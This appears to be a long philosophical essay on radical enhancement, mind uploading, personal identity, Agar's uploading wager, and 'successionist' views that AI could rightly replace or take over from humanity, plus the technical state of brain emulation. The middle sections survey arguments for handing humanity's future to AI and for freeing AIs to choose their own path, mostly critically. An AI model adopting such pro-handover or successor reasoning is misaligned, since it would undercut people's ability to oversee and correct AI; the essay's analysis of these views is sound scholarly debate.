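Turner and Schneider don't claim to know which theory of the person is true, and they doubt any experiment could settle the question, because an upload, a molecular duplicate and the original would behave alike and each would believe it was the original.

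Schneider is more hopeful about testing for consciousness. In her "chip test", surgeons replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for consciousness, and the awake patient reports whether anything has gone missing. The test could expose a bad chip, but it would probably miss one that failed only to produce experience, because that chip, like Dave's circuits, would still produce the usual reports. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies each forgotten name. The Alzheimer's patient probably knows about the assistant, but the person with the chips would perform every task as before, and nothing would alert them that their mind was shrinking.

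Given this uncertainty, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", or distrust of confident claims that a person would survive a move to a new material or a drastic change to the brain. They want a body such as the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate brain enhancements and make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies disclose side effects. Customers could also see a counselor first, as many patients do before a genetic test. Anyone who thinks the brain-based theory may be true should not let a machine take over the work of brain tissue. Electronic parts could assist healthy tissue without replacing it, and biological treatments could keep the brain working longer.

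Schneider's advice is for people with a good deal to lose. She told Horgan that she would stick to slow, biological enhancements herself, but that if she had a month to live because of a brain tumor, she might try some chips and hope that brain drain didn't set in. After hundreds of years of being herself, she might also want a change, and enhance even knowing that it could end her existence and leave only a "descendant".

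The advice to keep the brain protects the customer mainly if people are essentially brains. If they are essentially their memories and character, a drug that remade someone's personality would be more dangerous than a chip that left it unchanged. Turner and Schneider acknowledge part of this when they add that biological and supplementary enhancements may also be fatal if they go too far.

Schneider writes of "too many changes" but gives no number or test for how many is too many. The Philosophers' Magazine's reviewer says that patternism with a continuous path draws no principled line between uploading, which would kill, and small gradual enhancements, which presumably would not. The review raises this as a problem for the theory Schneider criticizes, but she needs such a line just as much to explain why Merge would be deadly if learning a language is safe.

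Schneider could answer that a boundary can be blurred and still matter. Nobody can say exactly which glass of whisky makes drinking fatal, but doctors are still right to warn against drinking two bottles. But doctors know that two bottles can kill because people have died that way, and there is no comparable evidence that Merge would be fatal. Unlike the treatment that produces Garbo, Merge need not remove much that was already in the mind, so it is a clear case of replacement only if the brain-based theory is true. Schneider gives good reason to think that radical enhancement could be fatal, but she doesn't show or claim that it would be.

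### Abilities that outrun what people care about

Agar's main objection to radical enhancement applies even to people who survive it. He endorses moderate enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), both of which Blackford discusses. He marks the edge of the human range with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Truly Human Enhancement* notes that he admits the border between moderate and radical enhancement may be vague. But his objection is to the clear cases. As Blackford says, people could argue about a drug that let someone run 100 meters in 9.2 seconds, but not about a device that let them run like a cheetah. Matching a machine as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse would be an even clearer case of radical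 enhancement.

Great ability can spoil an activity that people value. Progress Educational Trust's review of *Truly Human Enhancement* describes Agar's example of a chip that plays chess for its owner. The owner would lose the experience of getting better over the years, and with it the point of the game. The reviewer objects that this assumes a chip able to simulate every possible game and an owner who never adds any ingenuity. Agar doesn't need such a strong assumption. Chess programs have long been able to beat everyone, yet people still enjoy playing each other and treat secret help from a program as cheating, which suggests they care about doing it themselves. It also suggests that the chip's owner could easily solve the problem by switching it off.

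The loss of a desire is more serious, because the person who lost it would not want to switch the enhancement off. Agar thinks that many of our desires may depend on our having roughly the mental powers we have now, including our desires to look after the people we love and to honor our moral and political ideals. Radical enhancement might leave us able to do these things but no longer interested in doing them. He suspects that most parents would find the thought of ceasing to care about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them.

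Agar argues that even if the enhanced parent is perfectly content, that shouldn't reassure anyone, because some values are relative to a species. Members of one species can be right to value an experience or a way of living that has no value for members of another. A human deciding whether to become something else should therefore use human standards. Agar calls this policy the anthropocentric ideal and contrasts it with judging an enhancement by how much it increases some capacity. The enhanced being's approval counts for little, because the enhancement also supplied the standards behind that approval.

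The philosopher L. A. Paul describes the general difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some choices change the preferences by which people later judge them, so it is unclear whether to decide by the earlier preferences or the later ones. Agar uses the earlier ones, and so does Williams, because he holds that the new life must fit the aims a person has *now*.

Agar ties all this to biology, which adds little support to his argument. He defines being human as belonging to a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he thinks radical enhancement has a good chance of creating barriers to reproduction. Blackford replies that the barriers would be mostly psychological and perhaps no greater than those that culture and class already create. Ageless people might marry among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, and still belong to the species.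 In any case, if a mother stopped caring about her children, her ability to have more would not lessen their loss.

Blackford also doubts that all humans share many values beyond a minimum such as security and love of one's kin. If they do share more, the wish to escape human limits may be among them. People have complained about old age and ignorance for a very long time. Someone who longs to understand the universe, and suspects that a human brain can't, has a human reason for wanting a better one. Agar accepts that people desire longer lives and greater powers, but he worries that enhancement would serve those desires and sacrifice other desires. That worry seems reasonable, but it calls for judging how much a particular enhancement would sacrifice, and it is no longer a reason to reject a whole class of enhancements in advance.

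### Children and adventurers

Blackford uses childhood as an example of a change in values that people want in advance. Children generally wish to be adults, even though they sense that adults have different priorities. A six-year-old who sees no value in tax law and little in romance may later build a life around both. If we should never accept a change that we could not value beforehand, it is hard to see how anyone could have agreed to grow up. Becoming a parent, a doctor or a soldier is similar. Our present values already include some openness to having other values later.

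Neil Levy, a philosopher who debated uploading with Agar, compared it to planning for retirement. A man in his early fifties may take up bridge, which bores him, because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. Levy argued that it might likewise make sense to invest in uploading now for the sake of people who will want it. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) reports Agar's reply that the bridge player is preparing for a recognizably human old age. He wants company and something to do, and he can see how bridge would provide them. Agar held that a person about to become a vast electronic intellect can't foresee their needs in this way.

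Williams's condition about aims helps explain why Agar's answer has some force. The bridge player easily meets the condition, and the child roughly meets it, since children can watch adults and imagine being one. Blackford concedes that radical enhancement is different. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, he says it is more like an adventure than an aspiration, because nobody has done it yet and there are no mentors or handbooks. He therefore thinks people have to reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, pausing to take stock.

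The lack of examples would be temporary, because once some people had undergone radical enhancement, others could observe how they behaved. Asking them whether they were glad would not be enough, for the reason Agar gives, but others could see whether they still visited their mothers and brought up their children. Such evidence would be relevant because Agar's fear about parents concerns conduct as well as feeling. The fear would lose much of its support if the first thousand enhanced parents were as devoted as before. If they drifted away from their families, everyone else would have a strong reason not to follow them, however happy they said they were.

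### Agar's wager against uploading

Agar argues that uploading in particular carries a risk of death, which he bases on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in papers covered in Chinese characters, which mean nothing to him. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes them back. To the people outside, he seems to understand Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle thinks computers are in the same position, since they manipulate symbols without understanding anything. If he is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts, and uploading is a form of death.

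The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to uploading, thinks that computers will be able to think. Agar doesn't try to settle the dispute. He sets it out as a bet, modeled on Blaise Pascal's wager about belief in God:

| | Uploads are conscious | Uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows | You live, with the same enhancements |
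| Upload | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

The bet also covers gradual uploading, because Agar uses "uploading" to mean any step, sudden or gradual, after which circuits rather than neurons mainly carry a person's mind. He does not object to replacing outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that a rule against doing anything that might entail death can't guide action, because too many actions, such as crossing the road, fall under it. Levy also thought the risk from uploading was probably lower than Agar supposed. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Agar conceded the point about the rule. Pascal could ignore the odds because he was offering an infinite reward, but the rewards of uploading are finite, so the odds matter.

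Agar still thinks the risk is too high, because even people who are confident that computers can think should take seriously the chance that intelligent opponents with the same evidence are right. Someone might be 80% sure that Kurzweil is right, defend him vigorously in a seminar, and still refuse a 20% chance of death. Agar also imagines an omniscient being who offers a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. He is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this example merely restates the wager, and that it makes refusal too easy because the prize is small, whereas people do risk their lives when enough is at stake.

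Whether uploading is worth a risk of death depends on how much better life as an upload would be. Suppose that being dead scores zero, an enhanced biological life scores 100, and the scores reflect how much a person wants each outcome. If uploading carries a 20% risk of death, it is the better bet when life as an upload scores more than 125, because 80% of 125 is 100. That is a modest requirement if uploads would be millions of times more intelligent, as Kurzweil expects.

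But Agar's table understates the risk, because a conscious upload might still be somebody else. This is why Turner and Schneider separate consciousness from identity. If there is a 20% chance that the upload is unconscious, and a further 20% chance that a conscious upload isn't you, your chance of survival falls to 64%. Life as an upload then has to score more than about 156.

Agar needs to show that radical enhancement would add little that people now want beyond what moderate enhancement would give them, and he tries to do this by comparing enhancement to lotteries. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, he thinks, moderate enhancement would let people live long and healthy lives, learn foreign languages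 and play bridge better, and few of their present desires require anything more. Further enhancement might even make their lives worse by their present standards, if it stopped them caring about their families. This is plausible for someone who mainly wants a pleasant life, but less so for someone whose strongest wish is to understand what no human brain can, or to have a say in a world where machines make the decisions.

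Agar also speculates that speed could extinguish consciousness. The brain's unconscious work, such as keeping us upright or judging the flight of a tennis ball, is very fast compared with conscious thought, so perhaps nothing conscious can run a million times faster than we do. But those processes may be unconscious for reasons unrelated to speed, and all the parts of an upload would speed up together. The possibility therefore adds only a little to the risk.

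The score of 100 for staying behind is also open to question. Agar assumes that people who refuse to upload can expect very long lives, because treatments for aging are likely to arrive before uploading does. He allows that uploading could be rational for someone who is terminally ill and has no such treatments. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people choosing whether to upload will know which technologies are available, so forecasts about which will come first are of no use to them. These forecasts are more useful to researchers deciding what to work on today.

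People who stay biological might lose more than their health. Agar himself sees little chance of a stable social compact between uploaded minds whose powers keep growing and biological humans whose powers hardly change. If he is right, the people who refuse to upload may not get the long and comfortable lives he promises them, which weakens his case for refusing. Suppose that living at the mercy of much more powerful minds cuts the value of staying biological from 100 to 60. With the original 20% risk, uploading would then be the better choice if life as an upload scored more than 75. Life as an upload could therefore be considerably worse than the life Agar has in mind and still justify the risk.

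Even if uploading is a sensible bet for each person, it doesn't follow that everyone should upload, because their risks aren't independent. If a thousand people each face a 20% chance of dying in surgery, about 200 of them will die. But if the 20% is the chance that Searle is right about computers, either all thousand survive uploading or none do. If all of humanity uploaded, there would be a 20% chance that no conscious humans were left, and the machines that replaced them would still report that they had survived.

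## The view that successors count by descent and endorsement

Some writers think humanity could continue through superintelligent successors as it has through earlier generations. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, but humanity has carried on through new people. In these writers' view, it therefore matters little whether any particular person survives an upgrade. It matters more whether the successors descend from us and whether we could approve of them. This view goes further than Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters in survival, because a successor need not share any memories with anyone now living.

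### Nesov's two conditions

Nesov's definition of the future of humanity is the most exact statement of the view. It includes what originates in our civilization, but sufficiently alien AIs must also be endorsed on reflection from within that civilization. The full version, in a footnote to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, adds that a distant future may have no minds at a human level, and that many of its minds will probably never have been human.

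On this view, those descended from humans count as stakeholders automatically, like citizens by birth, while outsiders need endorsement, like immigrants seeking naturalization. Existing stakeholders give the endorsement, so an AI cannot admit itself. They must also understand what they are approving, so approval won by deception would not count.

One odd result of this arrangement is that an uploaded tyrant would count as a stakeholder without anyone's approval, while a kind but very strange AI would need it. Nesov doesn't say how alien a mind can be before it is too alien to count. Biological humans would do all the endorsing today, but as the membership changes, minds that were never human might do most of it, and a long series of approvals could admit successors that nobody alive now would accept.

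In the comments below the essay, Nesov considers how few resources a superintelligence would need to keep humanity going. If even uploading everyone seemed to take too many, it could restart humanity later from genetic data, with internet archives to restore the culture and AIs pretending to be humans as the first society. He isn't recommending this, and he accepts that it would kill everyone now living, but he says it would preserve the future of humanity. Humanity would survive by his definition, even though all of us would be dead on any theory of personal identity.

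### Mind children

The idea that machines could be our heirs is much older than the present AI boom. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1987 that machines would grow from simple devices into something beyond everything we know. He thought we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Moravec also expected human minds to move from their bodies into code, and he drew no sharp line between those minds and the robots. The usual name for these heirs, "mind children", comes from the title of his 1988 book.

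In Moravec's picture, the approval is mutual, since we are proud of the machines and they acknowledge us. But a machine could call itself our descendant and still treat us badly.

The economist Robin Hanson took up Moravec's phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He thinks future AIs are "literally our descendants" and that people are wrong to picture them as rival aliens who happen to live alongside us. Natural selection, he argues, favors instincts for helping one's descendants, even very different ones, so an instinct to fight AIs for being strange is an evolutionary mistake. He thinks we should free AIs to choose what they will become.

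The appeal to natural selection is the weakest part of this view. The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson conflates cultural inheritance with genetic inheritance. AIs carry nobody's genes, so selection for looking after one's children gives no reason to look after AIs. And people have no duty to want whatever natural selection favors, such as donating as much sperm as possible.

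Hanson makes a better argument in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. He expects human values and styles to change greatly even without AI, with no "human core" that stays fixed. Early AIs would fit into jobs that humans had done, so he expects them to share many of our values and habits. Their values would drift along with ours while AIs were a minority of the economy, and would keep drifting after AIs came to dominate it. Someone who rejects AIs merely because their values will end up different should therefore also reject their own remote descendants.

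In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint behind this view. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder, steal and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson believes neither claim, so he regards the extra fear as partiality towards one's own group. Carlsmith says the dispute depends on whether Hanson is right to disbelieve them.

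That seems correct, and it means descent matters very little. We would have reason to welcome AIs that respected our lives and property as well as our grandchildren would, whether or not we called them our descendants, and their ancestry would be no comfort if they didn't. King Lear's elder daughters were his descendants, and they still shut him out in a storm after he gave them his kingdom.

It is also unclear whose descendants AIs would be. Only a few thousand people build the most advanced systems. If one family's children inherited the Earth, everyone else would hardly feel that their own line had survived. Hanson's defenders can reply that AIs have a much wider cultural ancestry than any family because they learn from text by an enormous number of people, though most of those people didn't know their writing would help create AIs.

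### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella thinks successors should be worthy as well as descended from us. He hosts The Trajectory, an interview series about how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Shapiro (2026) reports in *“AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor”* that Faggella believes we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. His central term is "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Faggella therefore distinguishes minds by how valuable they are, and gives a mind no special status for having once been human.

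Faggella's guests disagree about what kind of successor would be worthy. In The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the cosmologist wants us to step aside for conscious successors. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith argues that the successor should be a wiser civilization that uses AI. His answer is closer to Nesov's, because a civilization can change a great deal and still include the people who started it.

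Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives a more detailed list in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He starts with an argument at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, when Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander can imagine siding with either man, depending on the future. In one future, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we couldn't understand and remember us fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

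He then looks for the features that make the difference. Consciousness comes first, since a universe without it might be a total loss, and conscious minds may be only a small subset of the minds that are good at getting things done. He would also prefer successors who were distinct individuals, because millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive than a nation. He wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to continue. Almost any machine would study physics because it is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains are built, and a system optimized for one goal might have no music.

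These features are more useful than a general demand for worthiness, because people could try to find out whether a given AI had them. But Alexander is uneasy even about a successor with all of them. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander's explanation is that rights to life, liberty and property outweigh the aliens' merits. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

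The alien example is a strong objection to Faggella's position as Shapiro describes it. If superiority entitled a successor to take our place, the aliens would be entitled to it too. Faggella could answer that we have a duty only to successors we create, but then he would be relying on descent again. Alexander's condition about force is also incomplete, since people can lose everything without violence. In his cheerful story, humans may die out because robots are more fun than real relationships.

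### Enhanced humans and AIs trained on human culture

Alexander doubts that many humans would merge with AI. He argues that people haven't merged with swords or cars, and that merging with an AI would mean rewiring the brain until it was unclear in what sense it was still yours. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but then the humans stopped adding anything. If the same happens in other kinds of thinking, most of the most capable minds will be AIs that were never human, so it matters a great deal whether they could count as our successors.

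| | What makes a successor count or acceptable | Enhanced human | AI trained on human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Origin in our civilization, or endorsement | Counts | Counts unless too alien, in which case it needs endorsement |
| Moravec | Descent that we can be proud of | Counts | Counts |
| Hanson | Descent, however different the descendant | Counts | Counts |
| Faggella | Superior worth | Counts if worthy | Counts if worthy |
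| Alexander | Consciousness, individuality, art and curiosity, without force | Acceptable on these terms | Acceptable on the same terms |

Only Nesov treats the two differently. He calls AIs a "rival species", even if training on human data leaves them with some regard for us. His restart scenario makes this distinction hard to defend. If people restarted from genetic data and internet archives after everyone has died would still share humanity's origin, an AI that learned from the same archives seems to share a good deal of it too. The restarted people would also have human genes, but Nesov says that the future of humanity needn't be biological.

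Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, deliberately abandon the distinction. They think humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should save it from extinction. But if a catastrophe made the Earth uninhabitable for creatures like us, they would consider building successors to preserve that value and hand it down. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, who asks whether value could emerge from creating such beings, they explain that the successors would be AI systems rather than uploads. These systems would have as much knowledge as possible and the behavioral dispositions typical of human beings.

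One might object that an AI can learn from books how grieving people behave without ever grieving, whereas an upload copies the brain that does the grieving. This difference is real at the start, at least if such AIs aren't conscious, but it could shrink or even reverse. After enough upgrades, an upload might keep less than 1% of its links to the original person and care less about grieving people than a well-made AI.

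But the enhanced human and the AI have different histories. The enhanced human was once somebody's neighbor, made promises and owned a house, and no later change can alter that. The AI has no such past, however human its values are. This gives the enhanced human a reason, which the AI lacks, to claim that they were already a party to human affairs and never left, though it doesn't make them a better successor.

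### Torres and the bootloader

The philosopher Émile Torres regards most of these views as ways of accepting human extinction. Vox uses the term "AI successionists" for people who see AI as our rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if we went extinct. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that this label makes another group seem less dangerous than it is. Successionists want new AIs to displace us, while others in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, through enhancement or uploading. Torres thinks our species would die out in both cases.

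Torres separates creating or becoming a posthuman species from then replacing humanity with it. People who want only the first hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because biological humans would be of no use to posthumans and would take up resources that posthumans could put to what they considered better uses. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres adds that we would classify uploads as a new species because they would have no bodies, wouldn't age and could share memories with a click. Torres also predicts there that the rich would never let the masses join them.

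Torres is right that Nesov's definition permits the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, and that its defenders should say so plainly. But people can accept the definition without welcoming extinction, and the word "extinction" covers very different events. If every person freely chose to upload and survived, the species would end without anyone dying, though many people would still mourn it, as they might mourn the loss of a language.

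The argument about resources is more serious, though it doesn't show that posthumans would get rid of us. People look after elderly parents and old cathedrals that earn them nothing, but they have also wiped out many animals that were merely in the way. So anyone who hopes for coexistence should want protections that don't depend on the posthumans' continued goodwill. Torres is less persuasive about motives. Torres groups these thinkers into one movement, TESCREAL, in which T stands for transhumanism and L for longtermism. A transhumanist writing in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* objects to this grouping and says their motive is to improve the lives of everyone alive today.

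The dispute grew louder on October 5, 2026, when Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. In a 2014 post, quoted at the start of Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* in Arena Magazine, Musk had hoped that we were not just the biological boot loader. Altman used the image in 2017 for the fate that humans could avoid by merging with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) described the new post as recasting the old warning.

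In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collects reactions to Musk's remark. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally thrown off his mask. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to mean that we are building a successor species.

Musk's sentence leaves open what should happen to humans afterwards. A bootloader normally stays on the machine, because the computer needs it for every restart, and Musk's later remarks fit this milder reading. In December, 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026) that on a podcast from the magazine *Tablet* he refused to reduce humans to a bootloader. He said civilization should keep humans as a backup because they have proved reliable and digital superintelligence hasn't yet. This offers some reassurance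 about extinction but much less about status, since he also said that humans might be like a tribe of chimpanzees beside the machines, and a backup isn't consulted while the main system is working.

### Who endorses, and when

The successors' own approval would count for little, for the reason Agar gives about enhanced people. The endorsement has to come from someone else, preferably while they can still refuse.

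But people asked in advance may not understand the question. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that anyone who tells us to become posthuman must give us reasons we can endorse through our own deliberation. The reason offered is that posthuman life would be better. Vaccari thinks this claim needs a universal basis for comparing our values with those of posthumans, that attempts to supply one fail, and that posthumanity is therefore an unintelligible idea with no moral force.

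This seems too strong. Parents can't predict what their children will value at forty, but they can reasonably hope that they will be kind and have friends. Similarly, people today could endorse a few broad features, such as Alexander's, without understanding the art of a galactic civilization. But their approval would cover only those features, not whatever else the successors decided to do.

Whether humanity endorses a successor also depends on whose endorsement counts. A current example is "handover", the proposal that humanity should give a trusted AI control over its future. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and says that the general public strongly opposes it. AI builders disagree too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists several prominent people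 in AI who reject handover, including the researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, although Mowshowitz thinks that nobody has a better plan except not building superintelligence. If endorsement from "within" humanity means endorsement by a majority of living people, handover currently fails. If it means endorsement by the people best placed to understand AI, the result is much closer, but those people also have the most invested in the project.

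Some supporters would let the AIs do part of the reflecting. Forethought, a research group, makes the case for handing off to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy, arguing that a world that locks in something like our present values would probably miss almost everything worth having. It considers the worry that such AIs might reach moral truths that look strange and bad to us. The AIs' endorsement would then conflict with ours. Someone who sides with the AIs may be right about ethics, but can no longer cite human approval as the reason the AIs count as our successors.

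### A good future and a say in it

A future can be good even if humanity has no part in it. Similarly, if a family sells its firm to better managers, the firm may flourish and the family may be delighted, but the family no longer has seats on the board.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) makes this point against people who want humans to survive. She quotes Alexander's later view that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. Teslo doubts we could ever establish that it was aligned, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards or what part most people's consent would play. Even if Alexander is right about how pleasant life would be, humans would be benefiting from somebody else's decisions. Conversely, if uploaded humans governed cruelly, humanity would still hold power but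 use it badly, as it often has.

Endorsement can therefore be used as evidence that a future would be good, or to give successors the authority to represent us. For the first use, it helps to know what people would think if they were well informed and reflected for a long time, even if nobody ever does so. The second normally requires actual agreement from people who were able to refuse. A lawyer, for example, can't sign a contract for a client merely because the client would have agreed after enough thought. Nesov's phrase "endorsed on reflection" fits the first use much better than the second.

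Children are an exception, since they become full members of society without anyone voting them in. But they arrive a few at a time, among older people who bring them up and can still object to what they do. Enhanced humans, and perhaps some AIs, could join in the same gradual way, provided that unenhanced people were still around and had enough power to turn some of them away. In Nesov's restart, nobody from the earlier population would be left to accept the restarted people, though they might be charming and might build a world we would have loved.

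## Whether matching superintelligent AI requires changing the human mind

Most of the argument so far assumes that people would have to change a great deal to match superintelligent AI. Whether that is true depends on what gives the AI its lead, and on whether people could use its abilities without acquiring them.

### Where the machines' lead comes from

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power:

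- They take in and produce information quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once.
- Their working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- They can move to a better computer.
- Engineers can copy them exactly, memories included, and can pause them or restore them from a backup.
- The copies can pool what they learn, sometimes by averaging the changes that each copy's experience makes to the underlying network.

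A modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, while a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. Most neurons fire far less often because every signal uses energy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough calculation for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons and can use about 5.1 trillion molecules of cellular fuel each second. If each signal uses about nine million molecules, the average neuron can fire only about four times a second.

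A digital mind would not necessarily think millions of times faster than a person, because imitating one neuron takes many operations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would need one or two terabytes. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of the leading AI chips, could do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so a mouse brain would need about four to eight of them. If human neurons have the same requirements, a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. The largest AI data centers already have many more than that, though connecting the chips fast enough is a separate problem. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle to moving people to digital hardware.

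AI can already do work that would take experts a long time. Genewein and colleagues cite achievements from 2026 such as a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level AI.

Their standard for superintelligence is much higher. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert work in one year. One person could match this only by thinking hundreds of thousands of times faster, by working as hundreds of thousands of copies, or by having ideas so good that they made most of the work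 unnecessary.

### How far each route could go

Biological enhancement could leave most of a person's mind as it is, but it offers the smallest gains. Drugs such as caffeine and modafinil help some people concentrate, but they don't make neurons fire a thousand times faster. Embryo selection, in which parents choose among embryos by their genes, might make later generations somewhat more intelligent, but it changes who is born rather than enhancing anyone. Altering the genes of living adults might eventually do more, but their brains would still have to fit inside a skull and run on the energy a body can supply. These methods might someday produce people slightly cleverer than Einstein. That could be enough to match AI that was only slightly ahead, but not AI that did a research field's work in a year.

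Brain implants have made real progress, mostly at reading the brain. In November 2026 Neuralink announced that US regulators had approved LINK, which it calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had already taken part in the company's work. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that flexible threads record brain activity, and software turns intended movements into computer commands. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that another of the company's trials converts imagined speech into audible words in the patient's voice from before the illness. These devices give paralyzed people another way to use a computer or speak, but they don't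 improve anyone's memory or reasoning.

To do that, an implant would probably have to write to the brain as well as read it. Neuralink received a patent on one possible method on November 17, 2026. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would write to them. Although this is a patent and not a working device, the method would suit people who follow Turner and Schneider's advice to supplement brain tissue without replacing it, because the new neurons would add to the tissue, while the threads in Neuralink's present implant push it aside.

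Gradual replacement could go much further, because engineers could speed up, enlarge and copy a brain once it was silicon. But little of the necessary work has been done. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that researchers have developed mice whose cortex grew from human-derived cells, but this swaps one living tissue for another, and does not do so piece by piece in an adult. To build a part that does what a neuron did, engineers would first have to observe the neuron at work. Zanichelli and colleagues say current methods can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, while recordings from people cover only very small regions. In Chalmers's example, Dave would need new parts for about 860 million neurons every month.

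Scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer is the most researched route, but the animals involved are tiny. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, with about 166,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

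Mapping neurons has become much cheaper, falling from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 billion to 2.8 billion terabytes, which the best compression methods might reduce to around 20 million terabytes.

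A map is also not enough to make a brain work. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the model has no plasticity, meaning its connections don't change with experience, so the fly can't form memories. A human upload with the same defect might remember its childhood but nothing after the scan, and it could not become more capable because it could not learn.

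The methods that map every connection also require a dead brain, which technicians preserve and cut into extremely thin slices. Ideally, they would record the activity of all its neurons before death, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely hard in mammals for the foreseeable future. Engineers would therefore have to infer what each neuron did from its shape, chemistry and connections, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

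In a less demanding project, researchers at Stanford University plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, but the scans can't distinguish single neurons. Even a very good model of this kind might only be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs. An emulation also reproduces the processes that cause those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

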